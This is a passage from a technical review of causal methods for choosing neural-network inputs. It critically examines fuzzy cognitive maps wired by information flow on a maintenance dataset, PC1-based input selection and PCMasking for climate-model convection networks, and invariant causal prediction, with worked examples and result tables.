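Seven concepts allow 7 × 6 = 42 links. The team estimated the information flow along each one and fixed the weight at zero wherever the flow was not significant. Nine links remained. Three ran to failure, from air temperature, process temperature and tool wear. Five ran to tool wear, from product quality, air temperature, speed, torque and failure. The last ran from air temperature to process temperature.

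The experiment used information flow only to choose which links to keep, and training then set their weights. A linear Granger test with one lag would probably have kept almost the same links.

The team fitted the nine weights and φ by particle swarm optimization, in which candidate solutions (here 100) move through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best solutions found so far. The quantity to minimise was 80% prediction error and 20% a penalty on maps whose activations kept changing instead of settling.

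### The links compared with the failure rules

The team wrote that the links agree with the dataset's description. They also reported discovering that speed and torque affect failure only through tool wear. The rules contradict this, because a power failure depends on torque and speed alone.

The supposed indirect route has no basis in the rules either, because each product adds two, three or five minutes of wear depending on its quality, whatever the torque, speed or air temperature. The map therefore leaves out three of the six direct causes of failure and includes three links to tool wear that the rules do not support. Those links could be chance results or side effects of fitting a linear model. Product quality does set the rate of wear, but its estimated flow to tool wear was smaller than the flows from air temperature and torque.

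The links are missing because the estimator relates the measurements in one row to failure in the next, while the rules work within a row. Let F(n) be 1 if the machine fails in row n and 0 if it does not. The estimator regresses the change F(n+1) − F(n) on the values of all seven variables in row n. F(n) is one of those variables, so its coefficient absorbs the −F(n) on the left-hand side, leaving a regression of F(n+1) on the measurements in row n. But under the rules, F(n+1) depends on the torque in row n+1.

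The dataset draws a new random torque for every row. One product's torque therefore carries no information about whether the machine will fail on the next, and the true regression coefficient is zero. Air temperature, by contrast, follows a random walk and changes little from one row to the next. Its value in row n is a good substitute for its value in row n+1, so the method finds a link. The same distinction accounts for all six inputs:

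| Input | Failure rules it enters | How it varies from row to row | Direct link to failure found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | Heat dissipation | Random walk | Yes |
| Process temperature | Heat dissipation | Air temperature plus a random walk | Yes |
| Tool wear | Tool wear, overstrain | Builds up until the tool is replaced | Yes |
| Torque | Power, overstrain | New random value | No |
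| Rotational speed | Heat dissipation, power | New value with random noise | No |
| Product quality | Overstrain | Changes with the product | No |

The method thus found the causes that carry over from row to row and missed the rest. Shuffling the rows would not change the cause of any failure, but it would eliminate all the information flows.

This failure is worse than the one with white noise in the previous section, where a significance test could still detect the cause. Here the regression coefficient is zero, so more data would not help.

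The team checked beforehand that the estimator could handle a yes-or-no variable such as failure. They took the three-series simulation from the previous section, reduced each series to zeros and ones, and found the same two significant links. But every cause in that simulation takes effect one step later, so the check could not have revealed a problem with causes that act within a step.

### Possible replies

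Liang could answer that the method did what its definition requires. He defines a cause by its effect on how another variable evolves, and the torque in one row has no effect on failure in the next. However, he also says his framework starts from a structural causal model, and torque would be a parent of failure in such a model of this machine. An engineer also needs to know about the torque after a power failure, and the team presented the map as a tool for finding the root causes of faults.

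Another possible reply is that the rows could be treated as panel data instead of a time series. Panel data consist of many units, each observed at two or more times. Liang and colleagues say the same formula also holds for such data, citing Rong and Liang's *Panel Data Causal Inference Using a Rigorous Information Flow Analysis* (2021), which derived the result. That paper applied it to 15 Asian countries to estimate the links between economic growth, energy use, trade and energy prices. But the maintenance dataset has only one row for each of its 10,000 products, so there is no change over time to put into the formula.

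A better defence is that the sampling was too coarse. In a real machine, excessive torque comes before the breakdown, if only by a fraction of a second. If measurements were taken often enough to capture that delay, the torque would last for several samples and the estimator might well find the link. The limitation therefore applies to data in which causes act faster than the sampling interval, as they do in this dataset.

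### Accuracy and explanations

The team compared the map with seven other models by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other nine. They also tested whether each model could explain the faults it detected. For each fault, they ranked the inputs by the size of their final activation and counted the explanation as correct if the right variable came first. For a power failure, either torque or speed counted as right.

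| Model | Accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Map wired by information flow | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Best of 91 randomly wired maps | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Fully connected map | 85.1% | 76.7% |
| LTCN, a related recurrent network | 95.2% | 74.3% |
| Map wired by correlation | 81.0% | 50.5% |

The fully connected map is the fairest comparison, because it has the same update rule and training method but keeps all 42 links. Removing 33 of them lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and raised the share of correct explanations by 10.8 points. LTCN was 13 points more accurate than the map wired by information flow.

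The team added accuracy to the share of correct explanations and called the sum "aggregate power". The information-flow map scored highest at 1.697, ahead of LTCN at 1.694. The team did not report how much the results varied between the ten parts, and without that, such a small lead doesn't mean much. The sum also gives equal weight to accuracy and explanation.

The team generated 91 randomly wired maps, with between 10% and 100% of the possible links, and kept the best one. Although its wiring involved no causal analysis, it came within four points of the information-flow map on explanations and almost matched its accuracy. The two maps used different update rules and outputs, so the comparison is not exact. Still, much of the benefit may come from trying out sparse maps, whether or not their links are causal.

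#### Which faults the map explained

The results for each type of fault show where the higher score came from:

| Fault | Information-flow map | Fully connected map | Best random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wear | 98.3% | 38.4% | 59.9% |
| Heat dissipation | 97.8% | 92.4% | 79.3% |
| Power | 58.4% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Overstrain | 95.4% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Most of the advantage over the fully connected map comes from tool wear failures. On power failures, whose two causes have no direct link to failure in the information-flow map, it did much worse than either rival. (The four figures for the fully connected map average 78.5%, not the reported 76.7%, possibly because of how the team averaged over the ten parts.)

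The overall score gives the four types of fault equal weight, but tool wear failures are the rarest, with 51 in the dataset against 115 heat dissipation, 95 power and 98 overstrain failures. Weighting the types by these numbers gives 86.8% for the information-flow map, 86.3% for the best random map and 84.3% for the fully connected one. This calculation assumes that each model detects all types of fault equally well, which cannot be checked from the published figures.

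Final activations also have a problem as explanations. Product quality, air temperature, speed and torque have no incoming links in the information-flow map. Their entries in X are therefore always zero, and the update rule leaves each at (1 − φ) times its starting value. The trained weights have no effect on how these four rank against one another, which depends only on how high each measurement is relative to its usual range.

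Tool wear does have incoming links, but in a tool wear failure it also starts near the top of its range. A baseline that names the input with the highest normalised value might therefore do well on this test. The team did not try one, so the 87.5% score is weak evidence that the causal links produced the explanations.

The team measured each input's overall importance by counting its links. Tool wear ranked first with six, and seven of nine other machine learning models also ranked it first. But three of its six links are the ones the rules don't support. Torque tied for last with one link, although it appears in two of the rules and six of the nine models ranked it second.

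#### What the accuracy figures measure

The accuracy figures do not describe a normal factory. At most 364 of the 10,000 rows are failures, so a model that always predicted "healthy" would be right at least 96% of the time. To prevent this, the team rebalanced the data with a method that creates artificial failures resembling the real ones. Their figures imply that they rebalanced the test data too. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

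κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the information-flow map, an accuracy of 0.822 and a kappa of 0.646 imply a chance agreement of 0.50. With the original share of failures, chance agreement would be at least 0.76. About half of the test rows must therefore have been failures, most of them probably artificial. If the team created the artificial rows before splitting the data, as the order of steps in their description suggests, some test rows closely resembled training rows.

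In a factory with the original share of failures, far more of the alarms would be false. If each model is as accurate on failing machines as on healthy ones, about one in seven alarms from the information-flow map would be real, compared with about two in five from LTCN.

### Later claims and later work

Liang and colleagues later described the experiment in stronger terms than the original team had used. They write that spurious correlations in the network "are effectively removed" and that prediction and generalization improve. But three of the nine remaining links have no basis in the failure rules, and accuracy was lower than with all the links in place. The experiment did not test generalization to a new domain, because every training and test row came from the same artificial machine. The original team called the study a proof of concept, acknowledged the value of testing on more datasets,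 and published their code and data so that others could repeat the work.

Follow-up work has focused on explaining existing maps. *Advancing Explainable AI with Causal Analysis in Large-Scale Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Tyrovolas, Kallimanis and Stylios, 2024) gives a fast way to compute the total effect of one concept on another. It uses an older definition in which the effect along a path is the smallest weight on that path, and the total effect is the largest path effect. In the paper's four-concept example, concept 2 reaches concept 3 by two paths, one with weights 0.68 and 0.6 and the other with weights −0.7 and 0.36. The path effects are 0.6 and −0.7, so the total effect is 0.6.

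Under this definition, the negative path does not change the total. In a linear system without loops, the total effect would instead be the product of the weights along each path, summed over the paths. This gives 0.408 − 0.252 = 0.156, so the negative path would cancel more than half of the positive one.

The new algorithm adds links from strongest to weakest and uses a binary search to find the weight at which a path first connects the two concepts. For fully connected maps with 13 concepts, an exhaustive search took an average of 6,822 seconds and the new algorithm about 0.03 seconds. With 1,000 concepts, the new algorithm took under 11 minutes. Tyrovolas and colleagues measured only running time, on randomly generated maps. The algorithm takes the weights as given, so the total omits the effect of any causal link missing from the map.

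Tyrovolas's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence based on Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2025), reports that maps wired by information flow outperformed classic and more recent maps on both synthetic and real industrial data. This result would answer the objection that the 2023 study used a single artificial dataset, but the full text is under embargo until September 2028, so the new tests are hard for others to check. The thesis also introduces counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the inputs that would change the prediction. These explanations describe how the map behaves, and they describe the machine only if the map's links are right.

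Other specialists doubt that fuzzy cognitive maps are as easy to interpret as their users often claim. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* accepts that named concepts and visible links help, but points out that the activation function and repeated updates can make a map harder to understand. It warns that building a map without subject experts can leave out key causal relationships, as happened here with torque and speed. It also criticises the lack of standard tests for methods that train these maps. Gonzalo Nápoles, who co-wrote the review, developed the competing method LTCN as well as the update rule that Tyrovolas, Liang and Stylios adopted.

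*On the interpretability of fuzzy cognitive maps* (2023) proposes measuring importance with SHAP values instead of reading it from the links or the final activations. SHAP values divide a model's output among its inputs according to how much each one changes the result on average. The calculation accounts for the starting values, weights, activation function and update rule together, so it would not give torque a high score merely because the torque was high.

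*Classic Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Are Not Universal Approximators* (2025) reports that a classic map cannot represent some relationships as precisely as desired, however well it is trained. On real datasets, two classifiers with the newer kind of update rule did significantly better than the classic version. A map that combines this rule with information flow may therefore outperform classic maps because of the rule alone. The fully connected map in the 2023 experiment used the same rule and was more accurate than the map wired by information flow.

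## Choosing inputs by conditional independence tests: the climate model case

Conditional independence tests are another way to choose a network's inputs. The tests keep an input only if it adds information about the target beyond what the strongest other inputs provide. Jakob Runge, Veronika Eyring, Fernando Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues apply such tests to the problem Brenowitz and Bretherton faced, where a network represents clouds inside a climate model. Convection links all heights of the atmosphere, so the temperature and humidity at one height are strongly correlated with conditions at most others.

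The group argues that a network is more trustworthy without inputs that are merely correlated with the real drivers, especially when it runs inside a simulation, where its errors affect its later inputs. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues object that the usual remedies for unstable simulations, such as using deeper networks or leaving out the upper atmosphere, "fail to care for the causes".

### How PC1 removes inputs

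*Detecting and quantifying causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2019) introduced PCMCI for systems with dozens or hundreds of time series. The climate networks use only PC1, the first of its two stages.

Testing whether an input and the target are still related given the past of every other variable can miss true causal links. Runge and colleagues show this using the known effect of El Niño on temperatures in British Columbia. In monthly data for 1979–2017, the partial correlation between the two was 0.10 at a lag of two months. They then added an artificial series that El Niño drives but that has no effect on British Columbia. Conditioning on this series lowered the partial correlation only to 0.09, but the test detected the true link in 53% of simulated cases, compared with 85% when the added series was unrelated to El Niño. Adding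 six more irrelevant series reduced the detection rate to 40%.

PC1 avoids this loss by conditioning on as few variables as possible:

1. Start with every candidate input as a possible parent of the target.
2. Test each input on its own, and remove those with no significant link to the target.
3. Rank the rest by the strength of their link. Test each one again given the strongest of the others, and remove those that are no longer significant.
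4. Rank the survivors again and repeat with the two strongest others, then the three strongest, and so on.
5. Stop when too few inputs remain to form a larger set of conditions.

PC1 adapts the older PC algorithm, which in its full form tries every combination of conditions and can be very slow. PC1 tries only the strongest combinations.

Any test of conditional independence can be used in these steps. In an earlier talk on the climate project, *Climate-Invariant, Causally-Consistent Neural Networks as Robust Emulators of Subgrid Processes across Climates*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues give the test as partial correlation, with a lag of one time step. For a single condition Z it is

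ρ(X, Y | Z) = (ρ_XY − ρ_XZ ρ_YZ) / √((1 − ρ_XZ²)(1 − ρ_YZ²)),

where ρ_XY is the ordinary correlation between X and Y.

Suppose that humidity near the ground, B, drives both the humidity aloft, U, and the rain, R. Let the correlations be 0.8 between B and R, 0.7 between B and U, and 0.56 between U and R. Both inputs pass the first test. In the next round, the partial correlation of U and R given B is zero, because its numerator is 0.56 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0, so PC1 removes U. The partial correlation of B and R given U is 0.69, so B stays. With only B left, the algorithm stops.

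The second stage of PCMCI, the momentary conditional independence test, tests each surviving link again, conditioning on the estimated parents of both the target and the input. Conditioning on the input's parents matters when series change slowly, since two such series can look related merely because each resembles its own past. PC1 is deliberately lenient because this second test is meant to remove the false links it keeps. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017), an early version of the PCMCI paper, reports that more than 80% of the conditions PC1 selected in simulations with 100 variables were false positives.

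The group did not use this safeguard for the climate networks, although upper-air moisture that lasts about three hours changes little over a 30-minute time step. It did use a strict significance level in at least some of its tests, and combined results from thousands of places. This removes many chance errors, but not errors that have the same cause everywhere.

### What the assumptions do

Treating the surviving inputs as causes requires causal sufficiency, the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. The Markov condition ensures that an input that is merely correlated with the real drivers becomes independent of the target once the test conditions on those drivers. Faithfulness justifies concluding that a removed input was not a cause, and causal sufficiency is needed to conclude that a surviving input is one. Runge and colleagues also assume that the relations do not change over time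 and that no variable affects another within the same time step. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) later extended the method to effects within a time step, because measurements are often too far apart to show the delay.

Causal sufficiency is the weakest assumption in the climate case. In a modified version of the example, convection, which none of the inputs measures, drives both the humidity aloft and the rain. Its correlations with them are still 0.7 and 0.8, and its correlation with the humidity near the ground is 0.9. The partial correlation between the humidity aloft and the rain, given the humidity near the ground, is now 0.20. With 1,000 independent samples, a partial correlation above about 0.08 is significant at the 1% level, so PC1 would wrongly keep the humidity aloft as a cause of rain, and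 more data would make the false link more significant.

The group's data contain a hidden variable of this kind. Their simulation represents clouds with small models that run continuously, so a storm present at the end of one time step is still there at the start of the next. The storm affects both the temperature and humidity the network receives and the heating it must predict. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues leave information about earlier storms out of the inputs and assume it is of secondary importance.

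Runge and colleagues regard the absence of a link as a safer finding than its presence, because it does not depend on having measured every common cause. This suits input selection, which mainly aims to remove inputs. But neighbouring heights have almost the same temperature, so a true driver can lose nearly all its partial correlation once the test conditions on its neighbours. Beucler and colleagues warn in a backup slide of their talk that PC1 may drop a true link for this reason and then keep false ones in its place.

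A linear test can also miss drivers with nonlinear effects. Such effects probably matter here, because the networks became much less accurate when Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues replaced the nonlinear units with linear ones.

### From 8,192 columns to 48 inputs

The experiment used a simulation called SPCAM, in which each column of a coarse global model contains a small model that simulates storms directly. The small models have eight columns, each 4 km wide. The simulated planet is covered by ocean and has no seasons. The neural networks are designed to replace the small models. The 94 inputs are the temperature, humidity and north–south wind at 30 heights, the surface pressure, the incoming sunlight and two heat fluxes from the surface. The 65 outputs are the heating and moistening at the same heights, four flows of radiation and the rainfall. The group trained a separate network for each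 output so that each could have its own inputs. Each network has nine hidden layers of 256 units.

They ran PC1 for every output in each of the 8,192 grid columns, more than half a million runs in total. An input could pass in some columns and fail in others, so they needed a rule for combining the results. They tried two, both based on the share of columns in which an input passed:

- **Ratio rule:** keep an input if its share is above a fixed value, such as 9%.
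- **Quantile rule:** keep an input if its share is high compared with those of the other inputs.

The quantile rule in effect determines how many inputs to keep. With the threshold at the 0.59 quantile, it kept 39% of the inputs on average, close to the 41% that taking the top of the ranking would give.

For the main version, the group chose a separate quantile threshold for each output. They trained 20 networks per output, with thresholds from 0 to 0.95, and kept the network with the lowest error on validation data. This left 48 inputs on average, or 51% of the total. The independence tests therefore ranked the inputs, and prediction error determined how many counted as causal.

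Many of the 48 inputs had little support from the tests. The ratio rule at 9% kept 35 inputs on average, so on average at least 13 of the 48 passed in 9% of the columns or fewer. In an example from the talk, for heating just above the surface, a ratio threshold of 10% left 13 inputs and a quantile threshold of 0.55 left 40. The additional 27 included temperatures and winds at pressures of 3 to 14 hPa, roughly 30 to 40 km up. Those settings were preliminary, but the group later rejected links of this kind as spurious when the lasso selected them.

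An input selected in few columns could still be a real driver. The tropical rain belt is narrow, and 9% of the columns is about six of the grid's 64 rows of latitude, so a cause that acts only in the rain belt would not be selected in most columns. The group similarly argues that one strict threshold for all outputs discards important drivers. But their data do not show which rarely selected inputs are local causes and which are errors.

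The main pattern of the selected inputs makes physical sense. Heating and moistening depend most on conditions at the same height, and the air below about 600 hPa affects the whole column, as expected because clouds grow upwards. Sunlight is the most important driver of heating. The selection also links heating in the upper stratosphere to conditions throughout the atmosphere. The group suggests that these links come from a flaw in the simulation near its upper boundary. If so, the links may be correct for the simulation, but they would not be causal in the real atmosphere.

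Tropical cyclone forecasters use PC1 similarly but are more cautious about its results. *Selecting Robust Features for Machine Learning Applications using Multidata Causal Discovery* (2023) applies PC1 and the full PCMCI to many aligned time series at once, which it assumes share the same causal structure. *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting* (2025) divides the data into seven parts and keeps the predictors selected in at least four of the seven rounds. It too sets the strictness of the test by validation accuracy, but it describes the result as a plausible approximation that "should not be interpreted as truth" for such a complex problem.

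### Accuracy before coupling

On test data from the original climate, the causal networks were about as accurate as networks with all 94 inputs, so half the inputs were unnecessary for prediction.

To check whether the choice of inputs mattered, the group also trained networks on randomly chosen inputs and on those most correlated with each output. Both did worse than the causal networks. The lasso, with about as many inputs as the causal selection, did about as well. The comparison shows that the choice of inputs matters even when the set is small, but it does not show an advantage for causal tests over ordinary sparse regression.

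Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues criticise the links that the lasso selected, but they also point out that it can work as a causal method under the same assumptions as PC1, and they conclude that both methods found the key drivers. If the lasso counts as causal discovery, its similar accuracy supports choosing inputs by causal discovery, but then the independence tests, which take far more computation, need another justification.

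### One year inside the climate model

In the more important test, the group connected the networks to the coarse climate model, let it settle for a month, and then ran it for a year. They compared the results with the original simulation, which has a single belt of heavy rain near the equator. Climate models often produce a false second belt.

The table also includes a network that Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine published in 2018, on which the group based its own design:

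| Network | Average inputs per output | Ran stably? | Tropical rain belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, threshold tuned for each output | 48 | Yes | One |
| Causal, threshold 0.59 for all outputs | 36 | Yes | Two |
| Causal, some thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8 for all outputs | Fewer than 36 | No | – |
| Non-causal, 65 separate networks | 94 | Yes | Two |
| Non-causal, single network from 2018 | 94 | Yes | One |

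The causal network with tuned thresholds reproduced the temperature of the lower atmosphere and its variability well, but made tropical rain somewhat too heavy. Like every version with a neural network, it also had errors in the stratosphere, which the group attributes to the lack of ozone among the inputs. The non-causal comparison network was too cold in the tropics, produced too little rain and had two rain belts. In a conference abstract, *The key role of causal discovery to improve data-driven parameterizations*, Iglesias-Suarez, Eyring and colleagues (2023) wrote that the causal version "clearly" outperformed the non-causal one.

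That is true of the two networks they compared, but the other results in the table make it hard to credit the causal inputs for the difference. The 2018 network used all the inputs and had none of these faults, as the full paper acknowledges. Two of the three kinds of causal selection either produced a second rain belt or became unstable, and a causal version with tuned thresholds but a simpler architecture was also unstable. The non-causal networks ran for the full year, so this experiment offers no evidence that non-causal inputs make a simulation crash.

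Chance may explain much of the difference. Networks with almost the same accuracy on test data can behave very differently when run inside a climate model. The group accepts that training many non-causal networks would probably produce a good one. The causal version also had an advantage, because each of its 65 networks was chosen as the best of 20 on validation data, and the group describes no such search for the non-causal networks. A fairer test would train many networks of each kind from different random starting weights and compare how often they run well in the climate model.

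The climate model also ran about 20 times slower with the 65 separate networks than with the single network of 2018. It needed about as much computation as the original simulation, which defeated the purpose of using a network. The group presents the work as a proof of concept and expects that a causal network with several outputs could be faster.

### Warmer and colder climates

Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues repeated the causal analysis in simulations with the sea surface 4 °C warmer and 4 °C colder. The selected drivers were almost the same, and only about 5% of the links between different heights were inconsistent. They take this as evidence that PC1 finds physical relations that do not depend on the climate.

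The agreement shows that the procedure gives repeatable results, which is valuable when the inputs are this strongly correlated. It is weaker evidence that the links are causal. Convection moistens the upper air and produces rain in a warm climate too, so a false link between upper-air moisture and rain would appear in all three simulations.

Although the drivers were stable, causal selection did not substantially improve predictions in the other climates, probably because a true cause can still take values outside the training data. Air that is 4 °C warmer can hold about 30% more water vapour, so humidity near the ground will often exceed anything in the training set. Even with the right inputs, a network has not learned how the output responds in that new range.

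The earlier talk was more optimistic. One of its slides said that "eliminating spurious links also helps ML algorithms generalize to warmer climates". The example compared a network with 14 causal inputs to one with all 94 at predicting heating in the middle of the lower atmosphere, on a planet 8 °C warmer than the one in the training data. Beucler and colleagues suggested that eliminating spurious links might help because causal links are the same in every climate.

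Several differences could account for the conflict with the later paper. The talk showed one height, while the paper evaluated the whole column. The talk's network also used far fewer inputs, only 14, so fewer could leave their training range, which might help whether or not the inputs are causes. Such small sets were not adequate everywhere in the later paper. No network chosen by the ratio rule, which had produced the talk's shorter list, matched the non-causal network near the surface in all three climates, as the group required. In a conference abstract with almost the same title as the talk, Beucler, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues (2022) claimed only that causal selection reached similar accuracy with fewer inputs.

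For prediction in new climates, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues recommend other approaches and cite *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2021), which uses physical knowledge to rescale inputs and outputs. For example, it replaces temperature with a measure of buoyancy, and the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, which stays between roughly 0 and 100% however warm the air is. A warm climate then looks much more like the training data. The 2022 abstract reports accurate predictions in climates 8 °C warmer, in tests with three climate models. The talk also presented good results from combining the two methods, with 11 rescaled causal inputs, so causal selection could still help keep such a network small.

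### Learning the inputs during training

*Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations* introduces PCMasking, which chooses the inputs while the network trains and so needs no causal tests beforehand. Kühbacher and colleagues tested it on the same SPCAM simulation, again with one network for each of the 65 outputs, and trained each network for 18 passes through the data.

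During the first nine passes, the network uses all its inputs and minimises

(1/N) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ Σ |w| / d².

The first term is the prediction error over N examples. The second is a lasso-style penalty on the weights w of the first layer, where d is the number of inputs and λ is the penalty strength.

Each input is then scored by the length of the vector of weights that connect it to the first layer. Inputs that score below a threshold are multiplied by zero and the rest by one, so the rejected inputs no longer affect the output. The network trains for another nine passes without the penalty. To choose the threshold, Kühbacher and colleagues repeated this second phase with 20 values for each output and kept the one with the lowest training error.

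PCMasking was nearly as accurate as the causal networks and removed most of the same implausible links, such as those between temperatures high in the atmosphere and heating near the ground. It selected no inputs for moistening in the stratosphere, where the air is dry and there is almost no convection, while the causal networks had kept some. So PCMasking, which never tests for conditional independence, gave results at least as plausible as those of PC1.

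Kühbacher and colleagues put PCMasking's computing time at about 25 node-hours (hours on one machine of a supercomputer), a third of the causal method's 78, of which PC1 takes 53. These figures leave out the search for thresholds. Since both methods train 20 versions of each network, including the search brings the totals to very roughly 250 and 550 node-hours. PCMasking then needs about half the computing time of the causal method, rather than a third.

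Like the lasso's, this penalty does not distinguish causes from other useful inputs. PCMasking takes its mathematics from a method for learning causal graphs, but it estimates only the relations between the inputs and the output, not those among all the variables. Kühbacher and colleagues describe PCMasking as purely data-driven, but they set λ partly by checking which value gave physically consistent inputs, so physical knowledge helped determine how plausible the selection looked.

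Kühbacher and colleagues' analysis of a climate 4 °C warmer complicates the claim that drivers are the same in every climate. The inputs for the lower atmosphere did not change, but the pattern for moistening near 100 hPa moved upwards. Convection reaches higher in a warmer climate, so a method that finds real drivers should show this shift. However, a network restricted to today's causes at fixed heights may lack some of the inputs it needs in the future, and they accept that this may limit generalisation.

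They did not run PCMasking inside a climate model. They write that non-causal correlations "have not been found to be closely related" to unstable simulations, citing the causal networks experiment. Eyring and Iglesias-Suarez are co-authors of both papers, so the group had by then largely given up one of the original arguments for causal selection.

### Effects among the inputs of later networks

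Helge Heuer's doctoral work, *Toward Physically Consistent, Accurate and Stable Machine Learning-Based Convection Parameterizations for ICON* (2025), provides a better example of non-causal inputs that cause trouble. Heuer used detailed simulations of the tropical Atlantic to train several kinds of model to represent convection in the German climate model ICON. A U-Net, a network that compresses its input and then expands it, was the most accurate on test data. SHAP values indicated that the U-Net depended on the amounts of precipitating water, such as rain, already in the air.

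Precipitation is largely a result of convection, so the network was predicting a cause from its effect. Such an input works very well on test data, just as a cough helps to diagnose a disease. Inside a climate model, however, an error in the predicted convection changes the precipitation, which is then an input to the next prediction.

When Heuer removed these inputs, the simulations became more stable and ran for 180 days. They also represented extreme rainfall better than conventional formulas did. The mean temperature still had errors, and the distribution of water vapour was too smooth. This is stronger evidence for removing non-causal inputs than the comparison of rain belts is, because Heuer removed a specific group of inputs with a known physical role.

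This is not evidence for PC1, because Heuer used SHAP values and knowledge of clouds to choose which inputs to remove. PC1 might well have kept those inputs. Rain from a storm is often still falling when the next time step begins, and it would carry information about the continuing convection unless the other inputs described the storm completely.

*Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) suggests that a similar step, leaving out vertical velocity, might reduce spurious responses in a network that predicts the vertical transport of heat, moisture and momentum. It also warns that good results on test data do not guarantee a stable simulation. If the simulation is unstable, the paper recommends adding noise to the inputs during training, or trying many versions of the network and keeping those likely to run stably.

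Heuer's second study used the first of these methods, and its simulation ran stably for 20 years. The study added noise to the inputs, included physical laws in the training objective, and blended the network's output with a conventional convection formula according to how confident the prediction was. It also removed the effects of radiation from the training data so that the network learned only convection.

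*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) reports stable ten-year runs of ICON with a neural network that represents the formation of cloud droplets, ice and rain. It found that stability required careful selection of the training data and physical constraints, such as preventing the predicted mass of water from becoming negative.

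## Choosing inputs whose relation to the target is the same in every domain

Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues compared climates only after choosing their inputs. Invariance methods instead use the differences between domains to choose the inputs. They select inputs whose relation to the target is the same in every domain with data, in the expectation that this relation will also hold in new domains.

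The theoretical argument for causal inputs is strongest when the inputs' relation to the target must be the same in every domain. In the target's structural equation, Y := f(PA, U), the noise U is independent of the parents PA, so f and the distribution of U fully determine the distribution of Y given its parents. This conditional distribution therefore stays the same in any domain where f and the distribution of U are unchanged, even if the distribution of the inputs changes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and adds that researchers have only recently begun to reason in the other direction, from invariance to causes.

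### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues based a method on that reverse step and called it invariant causal prediction. It works as follows:

1. List every subset of the inputs, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether the regression of the target on those inputs is the same in all domains. A fast version fits one linear regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each domain as in the others.
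3. Return only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most α, then

P(all returned inputs are parents) ≥ 1 − α.

The set of true parents is invariant, so the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. The method returns only inputs that belong to every accepted subset, so whenever the test accepts the set of true parents, the method returns no input outside it.

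The bound holds for any number of subsets, however little the domains differ. It requires that the target's own mechanism is the same in every domain and that no hidden variable confounds the parents and the target. It does not require faithfulness or knowledge of which variables changed between domains. Bühlmann notes a weaker guarantee for cases with hidden confounders. If faithfulness holds, the returned inputs are still ancestors (direct or indirect causes) of the target.

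Peters and colleagues tried the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 samples of normal yeast as one domain and samples from 1,479 strains, each lacking one gene, as the other. They held back some of the strains to check the results. The method named eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked against the held-back strains, and six were right, whereas random guesses would be right about 9% of the time. None of the four rival methods got more than two of its top eight right. However, the method achieved this accuracy by naming very few of the roughly nine million pairs that could have been checked using the deletions. When Peters and colleagues loosened a threshold for how well the model had to fit, they got 21 pairs, of which nine were right.

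### Why the answer is often empty

A small system shows how the method can return nothing even with unlimited data. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

Y = X1 + e, X2 = aY + u.

X1, e and u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The strength a of the effect on X2 is 1 in one domain and 0.5 in the other. There are four subsets to test:

| Inputs | Best prediction and error, a = 1 | Best prediction and error, a = 0.5 | Passes? |
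|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 2 | Yes |
| X1 | X1, error 1 | X1, error 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.67 X2, error 0.67 | 0.67 X2, error 1.33 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2, error 0.5 | 0.8 X1 + 0.4 X2, error 0.8 | No |

The tests correctly reject both subsets that contain the effect X2. But the empty set passes along with X1, and the two have no input in common, so the method returns no inputs. This happens because only the effect of Y differs between the domains, while Y has the same distribution in both. Peters and colleagues point out that changes of this kind can only rule variables out as parents. Confirming X1 as a parent would require a domain in which X1 has a different distribution, for example one with a larger variance. The variance of Y would then change too, and the empty set would fail.

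*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) gives two conditions on the domains. When both hold, a subset of inputs is invariant exactly when it contains all the target's parents and none of its descendants. The parents are then the unique smallest invariant subset, and the intersection of all invariant subsets recovers them. In the example, the empty set passes the invariance test without containing the parent, so at least one of the conditions must fail.

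Strongly correlated inputs can also make the intersection empty. With a limited sample, the tests might accept one subset containing only the temperature at one height of the atmosphere and another containing only the temperature at the next height, and these two subsets share no input.

The result can also be empty because no subset passes. According to Bühlmann, this typically happens when the domain acts directly on the target, or when someone applies a linear test to a strongly nonlinear relation. A change in the amount of noise in Y is enough to make even the true parents fail. An empty result may therefore mean that the domains differ too little, in which case more varied domains would help, or that they differ in the wrong way, in which case more varied domains would make the problem worse.

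This method sometimes identifies relevant inputs in real data. Peters and colleagues analysed data on 4,739 American school pupils to find what influences whether a pupil later gets a degree. One domain was pupils living near a four-year college, and the other was pupils living at least ten miles away. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed the test for having the same relation to the target in both domains. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had a significant effect across all 1,565.

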